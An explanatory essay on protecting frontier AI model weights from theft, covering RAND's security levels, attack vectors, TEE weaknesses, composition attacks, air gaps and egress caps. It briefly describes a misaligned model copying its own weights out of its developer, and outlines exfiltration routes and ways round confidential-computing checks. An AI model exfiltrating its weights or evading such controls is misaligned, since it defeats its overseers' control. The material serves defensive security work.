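# Securing AI model weights: layered defence, assurance and residual risk

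## What are model weights, and who might steal them?

Model weights are the numbers that store what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the fixed quantities in that arithmetic. They start out close to random. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the model's predictions slightly better. The finished weights are saved as a file, and anyone who has that file, software that can load it and enough suitable chips can run the model.

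Weight security is the effort to keep that file secret while the developer uses it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. It drew on interviews with about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report deals with frontier models, which match or exceed the best of their time, and with closed weights, which the developer has not published. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, guarding a copy can no longer keep them secret.

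### Why a copy is worth more than access

Most people use a frontier model without having access to its weights. They send prompts to the company's servers and get answers back, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. The company can monitor these requests for misuse and close accounts, and it has trained the model to refuse some requests. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), an interview with the lead author of the RAND report, Nevo explains why these protections stop working after a theft. The company can't monitor a thief who runs the model independently, and the thief can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, a short further round of training.

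Stealing a model also spares the thief the cost of training it. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding salaries and infrastructure. Both models are now old, but they illustrate the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would still need chips and knowledge of the model's architecture (the layout of its calculation), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights. Getting help with one dangerous project would take far less hardware than serving millions of customers, which would require a data centre.

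Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND sequel on protecting research ideas, point out that a stolen training technique can improve many generations of models, but only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A stolen weights file can be used immediately, so it suits thieves who could never have built the model themselves. Weights are also easier to guard than techniques. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but frontier weights run to terabytes, and most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file.

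The theft of model weights cannot be undone. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and there is nothing to get back. A company can cancel a stolen password, but stolen weights keep working for whoever holds them, even if the company trains a replacement model. A stolen model does lose value as better ones appear. Nevo grants that this matters if the worry is competition between countries, though even there a theft might save the attacker years. It matters much less if the worry is that somebody will use the model to do something terrible, because a better model at the victim company does not make the stolen one less dangerous.

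### Where the weights sit and who touches them

RAND considers five environments in which a company has to protect its weights: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and deployment on another organisation's premises.

During training, the weights are spread over the memory of many chips and change constantly. The training software saves checkpoints, or snapshots of the unfinished model, and the engineers who run the job handle these as well as the final file. RAND warns about forgotten checkpoints left on disk. Research creates more copies. Staff fine-tune the finished model or study its internal workings (mechanistic interpretability), and someone may make a temporary copy for an experiment and never delete it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, lists four kinds of work whose systems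 need direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning, interpretability, and inference (running the model to get answers).

In both internal and public deployment, servers load the weights to run inference, and employees or customers see only the model's outputs, although some API customers can also obtain token probabilities or pay to have the model fine-tuned on their own data. Servers for public use must also stay reachable from the internet at nearly all hours. In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model itself, so the safety of the weights depends on people the developer does not employ.

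Across all five, many machines need the weights but relatively few people do. RAND's experts disagreed about how few. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Companies' public promises tend to be looser. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Meta committed to limiting access to its unreleased frontier weights to those "whose job function requires" it, without setting a number.

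### Five classes of attack and five levels of protection

Attackers range from amateurs to intelligence services, and a defence that stops an amateur may not slow an intelligence service. RAND sorts attacking operations into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for each. The table summarises RAND's definitions, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce unchanged.

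| Class of operation | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | SL1 "can likely thwart" these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 "can likely thwart most" of these efforts |
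| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3 "can likely thwart" both |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 "can likely thwart most" of these operations |
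| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the same state resources | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of these operations |

The numbers mark the top of each class, since RAND defines each as operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" the one described. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can. They classify operations rather than attackers, so the same state may mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly it wants what each company has. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of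 operations worldwide reach OC5.

The security levels do not guarantee protection. A system at SL1 to SL4 is only "likely" to stop most operations by the corresponding class of attacker. SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would do so, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build even that. Because the standard covers only "most" operations, a system can meet SL4 and still fail to stop some OC4 operations, and a state that can launch a hundred of them a year needs only one to succeed.

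Thiergart and colleagues expect the pressure from states to steal weights to be greatest when a company is close to fully automating AI research, because a model that can speed up the development of better models is worth more to a rival government than any chatbot. They also count the AI model itself as a possible thief, which RAND's classes do not. A misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended, might try to copy its own weights out of the company, and the draft standard treats this as a distinct kind of insider threat.

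### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the target's machines
- abusing genuine credentials, such as passwords and encryption keys
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, on the machine-learning software or through the model's own answers
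- unusual routes to data and networks, including wiretaps and the electrical or acoustic signals that computers give off
- physical access, from a planted USB stick to a military takeover
- supply chain attacks, which corrupt a product or service that the target relies on
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these attack vectors against real targets, though examples of the AI-specific ones are still scarce. RAND also had experts score how feasible each vector is for each class of operation.

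Most of the examples come from outside AI, and they are instructive partly because the victims were not careless amateurs. In Operation Triangulation, attackers ran unauthorised code on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. Security systems can also be bypassed by mistake, without an attacker. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token for its cloud service gave more access than its creator intended. A frontier model's weights would take up less space than that. In an example of physical access, people posing as overnight cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office installed keyloggers, which record what someone types, on its computers.

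In the best-known supply chain attack, updates from the software company SolarWinds carried a hidden backdoor to 18,000 organisations from 2019 on. The attackers, whom analysts link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, then focused on more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye. They had undetected access for about 14 months, according to the estimate Nevo gives.

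An attacker usually has to combine several vectors to get the weights. The complete sequence, from the first step to having the file, is called an attack path. For example, an attacker might use a phishing email to get a password, exploit a software flaw to reach a more sensitive machine, and then move terabytes of data out unnoticed. This last step, moving data out of a protected system without permission, is called exfiltration.

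A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so keeping software up to date offers no protection against it. Operation Triangulation used four zero-days. RAND reports market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million apiece, and an earlier RAND study found that after an exploit developer finds a zero-day, a median of five years passes before an outsider discovers it. Monitoring software and a modest number of extra barriers may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty can break the monitoring and the barriers as well. Some states have an easier way to build such a stockpile. Chinese rules, for example, require researchers to report flaws they find to the government.

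An insider is a person with legitimate access who steals the weights, or who is bribed, threatened or tricked into helping a thief. RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Nevo illustrates this with a chief executive who is 98 per cent confident in each of 50 employees, all of whom can read the full weights. If each employee's conduct is independent of the others', the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 per cent is an illustrative assumption. At 99.9 per cent the chance of a leak would drop to about 5 per cent, but few executives could say which of the two figures describes their own staff.

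### What has leaked so far

RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of a model that was then among the leading ones. It cites press reports on Meta's Llama, which appeared online in March 2023, and on a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. RAND attributes neither leak to a break-in by a criminal group or a state.

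No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's closed weights appears to have become public since then. There have, however, been many public reports of distillation, in which a rival sends a model a great many queries and trains a new model to imitate the answers. Just Security traces the signs back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with the Chinese company DeepSeek drawing large volumes of data through OpenAI's API. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale. RAND includes distillation among its 38 vectors because it can reproduce much of what a model does. The rival does not obtain the weights file this way, so a company could keep its weights perfectly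 secret and still suffer from distillation.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the victim might not know about the theft.

### Having controls and knowing that they suffice

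Since no single barrier stops every attack vector, companies practise defence-in-depth, using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to theft. RAND accordingly pairs each security level with a benchmark, a list of measures that its experts considered roughly the minimum for that level. Meeting the benchmark does not guarantee reaching the level. SL3, for example, means that certain attackers will probably fail, but a company could implement every measure on the SL3 list and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and calls judging which real systems meet a level "challenging and even controversial". Its experts disagreed about what the upper levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed that no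 system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its security claim. Residual risk is the chance and consequence of theft that remain after all the controls are in place. A company can have many controls, little assurance and only a vague idea of its residual risk. Even governments sometimes find that their controls do not work as designed. Many classified American networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, and automated tests check whether this is still true. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year.

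## Why does no single technique keep the weights secret?

A company would need far fewer controls if one technique kept its weights secret. Cryptography has techniques that do roughly this for other secrets. A technical primitive is a building block with a stated guarantee against a stated attacker, so other people can check it and build on it. The standard example is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that encrypts most protected disks and web connections.

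### What a solved problem looks like

A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can unscramble it. Cryptographers judge the cipher AES against an attacker who knows the whole algorithm, can collect large amounts of scrambled data and can even choose some of the messages to be scrambled, but who lacks the key and unlimited computing power. If engineers use AES properly, this attacker learns practically nothing about the other messages except their length. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, which allows 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

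Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking AES, so confidence in it comes from public scrutiny. The US standards institute picked it in 2000 from 15 designs in an open competition, and cryptographers have attacked it ever since without publishing a practical break of the full cipher. Keeping a design secret can hide serious weaknesses. RAND gives the example of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use worldwide. Its export version had a backdoor that cut the key to 32 bits, or about four billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try. The backdoor dates from 1995 and became public only in 2023.

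AES also comes with rules for combining it with other parts. One common arrangement, AES-GCM, hides data and detects tampering, as long as the sender never repeats a number called the nonce under the same key. Repeating it leaks information about the messages and lets an attacker forge new ones, even though AES itself is no weaker.

A technique for protecting weights therefore needs a clear statement of which attacker it defends against and what it guarantees. It also needs to be open enough for outsiders to try to break it, and to have known rules for connecting it to the rest of the system.

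### Encryption moves the secret into the key

Encrypting the stored file is the obvious first step, and RAND's benchmarks include it from SL1 on. SL2 adds a key management system and a ban on sending weights over unencrypted channels. Encryption works very well against a thief who steals a disk or taps a cable. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen, and encryption would have made its loss nearly harmless.

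But a chip can't run a model while its weights are encrypted with AES. The server has to decrypt them to answer a prompt, so a busy model's weights sit unencrypted in the memory of many chips almost all the time. Anyone who can read that memory can get the weights without breaking the encryption. LeftoverLocals, a flaw that researchers disclosed in January 2024, let a malicious program read private data from the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models.

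The key is also much easier to steal than the file. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its timing or power use, from which an attacker can work out what the machine is processing. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way because so little data gets through. But an AES key has at most 256 bits, so an attacker who gets one bit per second would have the whole key in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years.

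A person or program also has to control the key. An administrator who can retrieve it can be bribed to hand it over, and an attacker who takes over a program that fetches it automatically gets it too. The film industry had this problem with the Content Scramble System on DVDs. Every player had to be able to decrypt the disc, and once a decryption key leaked by accident, the system was permanently useless.

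### Computing on numbers that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of a and b, the computer can produce E(a + b) and E(a × b) without learning a or b. A language model consists largely of additions and multiplications, so a data centre could in principle run a model without being able to read its weights. Its security depends on mathematical problems that cryptographers have studied in public, and a published standard helps engineers choose safe settings.

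The obstacle to homomorphic encryption is its overhead. *Cachemir* (2026) presents a system for running text-generating models under this encryption. The largest model it tested was Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights and is tiny by frontier standards. The system packs up to 32,768 numbers into one encrypted package of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits. The package takes up about 29 megabytes, while the same numbers unencrypted, at the common 16 bits each, would take up 66 kilobytes. Encryption therefore makes them about 440 times larger, and at that ratio a terabyte of weights would become 440 terabytes. This is an upper figure, since the packages shrink as a calculation proceeds.

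The calculation also slows down. Each multiplication adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and eventually the computer has to run a slow refresh, known as bootstrapping, before continuing. Engineers must replace every function that isn't a sum or a product with an approximation, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Speed comparisons in this field need care. Cachemir's figures for rival systems are estimates, calculated by multiplying their theoretical number of operations by an average time per operation. The engineering is advancing quickly, though. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads homomorphic inference over several GPUs, and it cites another 2026 framework, Cerium, designed for "terabyte-scale encrypted inference".

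Most of this research, however, protects the customer's prompt rather than the weights. In the usual setting, the customer encrypts the prompt and the server holds the weights in readable form. Hiding the weights would take more computation, because after the first layer both the weights and the intermediate results would be encrypted, and multiplying two encrypted numbers is more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one.

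Homomorphic encryption would not fully protect the weights even if it added no computing overhead or delay. Some machine has to decrypt the answers, and the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights. An attacker who controlled the data centre could send that machine a slice of the encrypted weights in place of an answer, and the two would look equally random. The standard security guarantee covers attackers who only see encrypted data, not those who can get chosen pieces of it decrypted.

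Secure multi-party computation avoids a single key holder. It splits each secret number into random-looking shares on separate machines, which compute together by exchanging messages. For a weight w, one machine might hold a random number r and another w − r, and neither share reveals anything alone. The weights stay secret as long as the attacker controls no more than a stated number of the machines. One break-in might compromise three servers that share an administrator or an operating system flaw.

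Speed is again a problem. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference over long texts, cites PUMA, a 2023 system that took five minutes to generate a single token with the LLaMA-7B model. At that pace, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours. Later systems are faster, but the machines still have to exchange messages throughout the calculation, and a frontier model is far larger than LLaMA-7B.

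### The path of the weights through a trusted execution environment

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are much closer to practical use. A TEE is a hardware-protected area designed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The chip works on unencrypted data inside it, so it loses little speed. According to *πCreds* (2026), a paper on credentials that rely on TEEs, most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the main processor (CPU) and the GPU, and many language-model workloads barely slow down.

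*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe how the protection works on Nvidia's servers. On a server with an Intel CPU, the weights would travel roughly like this:

1. The weights start out encrypted in storage, and the server does not have the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer within the computer. Intel's TDX technology encrypts its memory with keys that the host operating system never possesses.
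3. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report on their state. If the reports check out, the developer's key service releases the key for the weights.
4. Software in the virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, using AES-GCM.
5. The GPU decrypts the weights into its own memory, which the host cannot read, and runs the model. If several GPUs share the work, encryption also covers the links between them.

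The arrangement depends on the third step, attestation. *πCreds* explains that the manufacturer embeds a signing key in the device, which uses it to sign a measurement, or fingerprint, of the code it has loaded. A developer can then check remotely whether the fingerprint matches that of the approved code. A match shows that the device is running the approved code, provided that nobody else has the signing key, but that code may still have flaws.

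According to RAND, for a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect weights, the key that encrypts them must originate inside the TEE and never leave it. The TEE must run only signed code audited in advance, and this code may output only the model's response. The hardware must also resist physical attack, which GPUs did not do in 2024.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a research agenda that drew on more than 20 experts, ranks confidential computing (the use of TEEs) as the fourth most important priority in AI security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all backed the idea in published documents. But the agenda describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. For example, companies struggle to manage keys at scale and to investigate a security incident on a machine whose contents they cannot inspect.

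### Cheap attacks on protected memory

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and its successor (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

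| Attack | Cost of equipment | Memory type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, the newer standard | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine; passed Nvidia's attestation with no TEE running |

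Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists can build theirs from second-hand parts.

None of the attacks broke AES. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a partial remedy, traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way the processors apply the cipher. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, and someone who watches the memory can learn from the repetitions. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that stronger protection so that the server version could handle a terabyte.

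For model weights, the stolen attestation keys are the most serious result. With such a key, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for any machine. A thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to make an unprotected computer look like a protected one. If the thief could then reach a developer's key service, and the service accepted any genuine Intel processor, it would release the decryption key for the weights. The thief would not need access to the developer's data centre. A developer can prevent this by accepting only approved processors in known locations, and Chuang and colleagues report that several TEE operators are introducing checks of this kind.

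The manufacturers responded that physical attacks lie outside what they promise to protect against. Intel (2025) says that its memory encryption offers only "limited confidentiality protection" against attackers with physical access and no protection against tampering. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, but says that an integrity mode on newer processors helps against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept to that position in its notice of 28 October, *TEE.fail* (2025). In a notice published the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that it plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a software update cannot fix the encryption on existing processors.

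The manufacturers have a point by the first test for a primitive, because they had stated which attackers they defend against, and those did not include one with physical access to the hardware. But a frontier developer has to worry about that attacker. RAND's OC4 operations include specialists in physical intrusion, and KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance programmes as plausible routes to a motherboard.

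Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root secret behind their attestation keys. *πCreds* lists other work in which researchers forged AMD attestations or let a malicious host read and change the memory of Intel's confidential virtual machines.

A GPU inherits these weaknesses from the CPU next to it. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation and code checking on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs both depend on a TEE in the CPU, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attack. Under their draft standard, the accelerator would protect itself. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host from the relevant memory before decrypting anything, then encrypt the results before restoring the host's access. The computing cores would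 also need protection against tampering, because the data is readable there. Chipmakers take years to develop such features, so companies that want them have to request them long in advance.

### When permitted operations add up to a theft

Chips that work perfectly and run only approved code may still leak the weights. An attacker who has taken over the host computer may be able to choose which approved operations run, in what order and on what inputs. The core operation of a language model multiplies a table of weights by a list of numbers. If the attacker can choose the list and see the result, a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else returns one column of the table exactly. Moving the 1 along the list returns the other columns. Blocking unauthorised code does not prevent this attack, because the model itself needs the same kind of multiplication.

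RAND gives an even simpler case, a function that returns a single weight when given its position. A researcher might want this for debugging, and one weight is worthless to a thief. But at a million calls per second, the function would return a trillion weights in under 12 days, unless something else limited the outgoing data. RAND also warns against letting staff run the model with any loss function they like. A loss function measures the model's error during training, and an engineer can write one whose value reveals the weights.

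Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent them. They see two promising approaches. In the first, the accelerator's built-in software checks that operations arrive in an approved sequence. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the CPU. The second merges many small steps into one larger program, a fused kernel, which takes an input and returns only a final result that someone has checked for leaks. A company could do this without waiting for chipmakers, but its software would be more complicated.

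The draft standard lists as an open question whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Serving customers involves repeating the same operations millions of times, so an approved sequence is easy to imagine. But interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, try new operations all the time and often need to look at the weights themselves.

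### Air gaps

An air gap stops attackers on the internet from connecting to the machines and stops programs on the machines from sending the weights out over a network. The SL5 draft would put training, research and internal deployment on an air-gapped network.

The copy of the weights that serves a public API has to stay connected to receive customers' requests and return responses, so an air gap can protect only the other copies. Even an isolated network needs new code, new data and replacement parts, which people have to carry in.

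Attackers have used this traffic for years. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET of 17 malware frameworks that crossed air gaps over 15 years. All of them used USB devices, and ESET suspected state involvement in every case. Almost half exploited a software flaw to start as soon as somebody plugged in the device, and many ran for years before anyone noticed. Attackers can also create such traffic by disrupting an important service, which may lead staff to connect debugging equipment to a machine that should have stayed isolated.

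Malware on an isolated computer may not need a USB stick to get data out. Researchers have sent data from such computers as ultrasound through the internal speaker, as radio waves from a disk cable, and as a Wi-Fi signal from the memory circuits. These channels are generally slow, so they are a greater danger to keys than to terabytes of weights.

An air gap also depends on people keeping it intact, whereas a cipher's strength doesn't vary from day to day. The roughly 300 unintended communications a year on classified American networks came from organisations that take isolation very seriously. Isolation is harder still for large developers because their computers are in several places. The SL5 draft lets its air-gapped network span distant sites through encrypted links, so the air gap again depends partly on encryption. Each link has two encryption devices from different suppliers, but the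 draft leaves open whether long-distance links can be made safe against states.

### Hardware built only for the weights

Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, keep their most sensitive keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use a key on request but never release it. RAND proposed building a similar device for model weights in 2024, and considered this far more robust than the other approaches in its report.

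Gekker and colleagues develop the idea into a secure weight module (SWM), a proposed device that would store the weights and do all the computing with them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. They point out that even the best TEE depends on dozens of components and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. An SWM would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would store the weights in write-once memory, with fixed pathways separating them from the inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would raise an alarm at any invalid operation. A device this simple might also be easier to verify mathematically than an ordinary GPU.

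Nobody has built an SWM. The agenda calls the complete module "likely several years away from production readiness" and cites estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would alone take 18 months to four years. An HSM contains a fairly simple chip, whereas an SWM needs the power of a full GPU in a sealed box, ideally with a performance loss below 10 per cent. The main existing standard for such enclosures, FIPS 140-3, was not written explicitly to counter state attackers.

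The harder problem is deciding what the device should be allowed to output. An HSM's signatures reveal nothing useful about its key, a claim backed by decades of cryptographic research. Gekker and colleagues say no equivalent body of work exists for AI inference. A model's answers depend on its weights, and nobody knows how to put a useful limit on how much a large number of answers reveals about them. Researchers have recovered one layer of weights, the embedding matrices, from several OpenAI models through ordinary API access. When RAND asked experts whether an attacker could extract a whole model this way, their answers ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

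A module could leak less by returning only the most likely tokens, adding a little noise or monitoring queries for suspicious patterns. None of these measures stops distillation, which the agenda describes as an open problem for many uses. If the module only runs inference, training, fine-tuning and interpretability work would also need other machines, each with a copy of the weights.

Attacks on certificate authorities also show that a thief may not need the secret itself. In 2011 an attacker broke into the account of a reseller for the authority Comodo and used it to issue bogus certificates, without copying Comodo's root key. Similarly, someone who took over an account with access to an SWM could misuse the model for as long as the access lasted. That is still much better for the developer than losing the weights, because the developer can close the account.

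### What a partial guarantee is worth

The experts RAND interviewed knew that TEEs were immature, but they still agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. Their position makes sense if the aim is to reduce attackers' options. Without a TEE, a dishonest cloud administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the host's operating system, may be able to read the weights straight from memory. A TEE that works as designed prevents this and leaves attackers with fewer, more difficult options, such as finding a flaw in the processor's own security or, as *TEE Anchor* stresses, getting an interposer onto the machine.

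The low prices in the 2025 research can be misleading. Fifty euros buys the circuit board, but an attacker must also get somebody past a data centre's guards and into the right server, and risk being caught. Bruce Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. These requirements may be prohibitive for a criminal group, but an intelligence service that can recruit a technician or tamper with a server before delivery may treat them as a routine expense.

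The value of a partial guarantee depends on what covers the part it leaves open. A TEE is weak against people who can touch the hardware, so a well-guarded building complements it by keeping them out. Two measures against remote hackers would not complement each other in this way, since RAND warns that extra effort against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

Some users of TEEs had left that gap. Chuang and colleagues tested their attack on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system that processes millions of dollars a month. BuilderNet relies on Intel's TDX so that users need not trust whoever runs the machines. Intel had designed TDX for data centres with a trustworthy operator, but in BuilderNet the operator was the potential attacker and could have the server on a workbench at home.

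## How far can limits on outgoing data prevent theft?

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. Encryption and trusted execution environments aim to keep attackers from reading the weights, but an egress limit can still help after an attacker has read them, because the weights are so large. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, while a useful answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, so a connection can have enough capacity for the answers and still have far too little for the weights.

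### A cap for attackers who are already inside

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, notes that weights can leave a data centre only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. If nobody can carry them out, a thief has to use the connection. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes a detailed design for controlling it. The building would have thick concrete walls and a single entrance. Its outgoing cable would be physically incapable of carrying the weights out quickly, and several independent devices would count the data passing through it.

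The draft SL5 standard takes up this idea. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that needs the weights in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network inside a single building, and use hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves it. They want this limit to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Companies have begun to limit outgoing data, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025.

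Among the techniques that a company could deploy today, a hardware cap on outgoing data comes closest to a technical primitive. It has a clear guarantee that even an attacker who controls every computer inside the boundary can send out no more than a set number of bytes per day. Outsiders can test this by trying to exceed the limit. A device that only counts and delays data is also much simpler than a processor with a trusted execution environment, so there are fewer places where it could have flaws. But unlike a cipher, the cap guarantees a maximum rate of flow rather than secrecy, and how long the weights stay safe at a given rate depends on several other factors.

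### The time-to-steal formula

A simple formula connects the cap to the time a theft would take:

T = W / (C × R)

Here W is the size of the weights, and C is the compression factor, which is 10 if the thief can shrink the file to a tenth of its size. R is the amount of data the thief can send out per day, which equals the cap only if the thief controls all the outgoing traffic.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes (TB) and the cap allows 100 gigabytes (GB) a day. A thief who takes over all the traffic needs 20 days to send them out. A thief who can hide stolen data in only 1 per cent of the traffic sends out 1 GB a day and needs 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Compressing the weights tenfold cuts these times to 2 days and 200 days.

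The hardware guarantees only the shorter time in each pair. The longer time depends on the thief wanting to stay hidden and on the company being able to notice if the thief sends data faster. A thief who used the whole cap would leave every customer without answers, and the company would have two days to find out why and disconnect the cable. Without a cap, the weights might be gone before anyone had looked into the outage. The extra time doesn't guarantee that the company would catch the theft.

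*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes three speeds of theft. A very fast leak is over before people can respond, while one that takes days or weeks gives a security team a chance to step in. If the leak takes months or years, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it. That loss of value offers little protection against a thief who wants the model for one dangerous project.

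If a company relied on the cap alone, without any detection, the total outgoing traffic over the model's working life would have to be smaller than the compressed weights. For the 2 TB model, with tenfold compression and two years of service, that means a cap of about 270 megabytes a day. A small research group could perhaps work within this limit, but a popular chatbot could not.

### How much traffic does a company need?

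In 2024 Greenblatt considered the ratio of a model's outputs to its size the main uncertainty in the proposal. There was some reason to expect a low ratio. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for spending a training budget well, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. If a company expected its best model to generate vastly more text than it was trained on, it would do better to spend more on training. A model might therefore generate roughly as many tokens as it has weights. In addition, most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which don't need to leave the building. Redwood Research gave the scheme about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60 per cent chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

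More recent traffic estimates are less encouraging. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, assume that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 TB. A cap that allowed all this text through would let a thief take the weights in about a day. A reader of the article estimated that each data centre produces 1 to 10 TB of output a day and that weights are also 1 to 10 TB. Both estimates are rough, but at 1 TB a day, a year's output would be 365 times the size of a 1 TB model.

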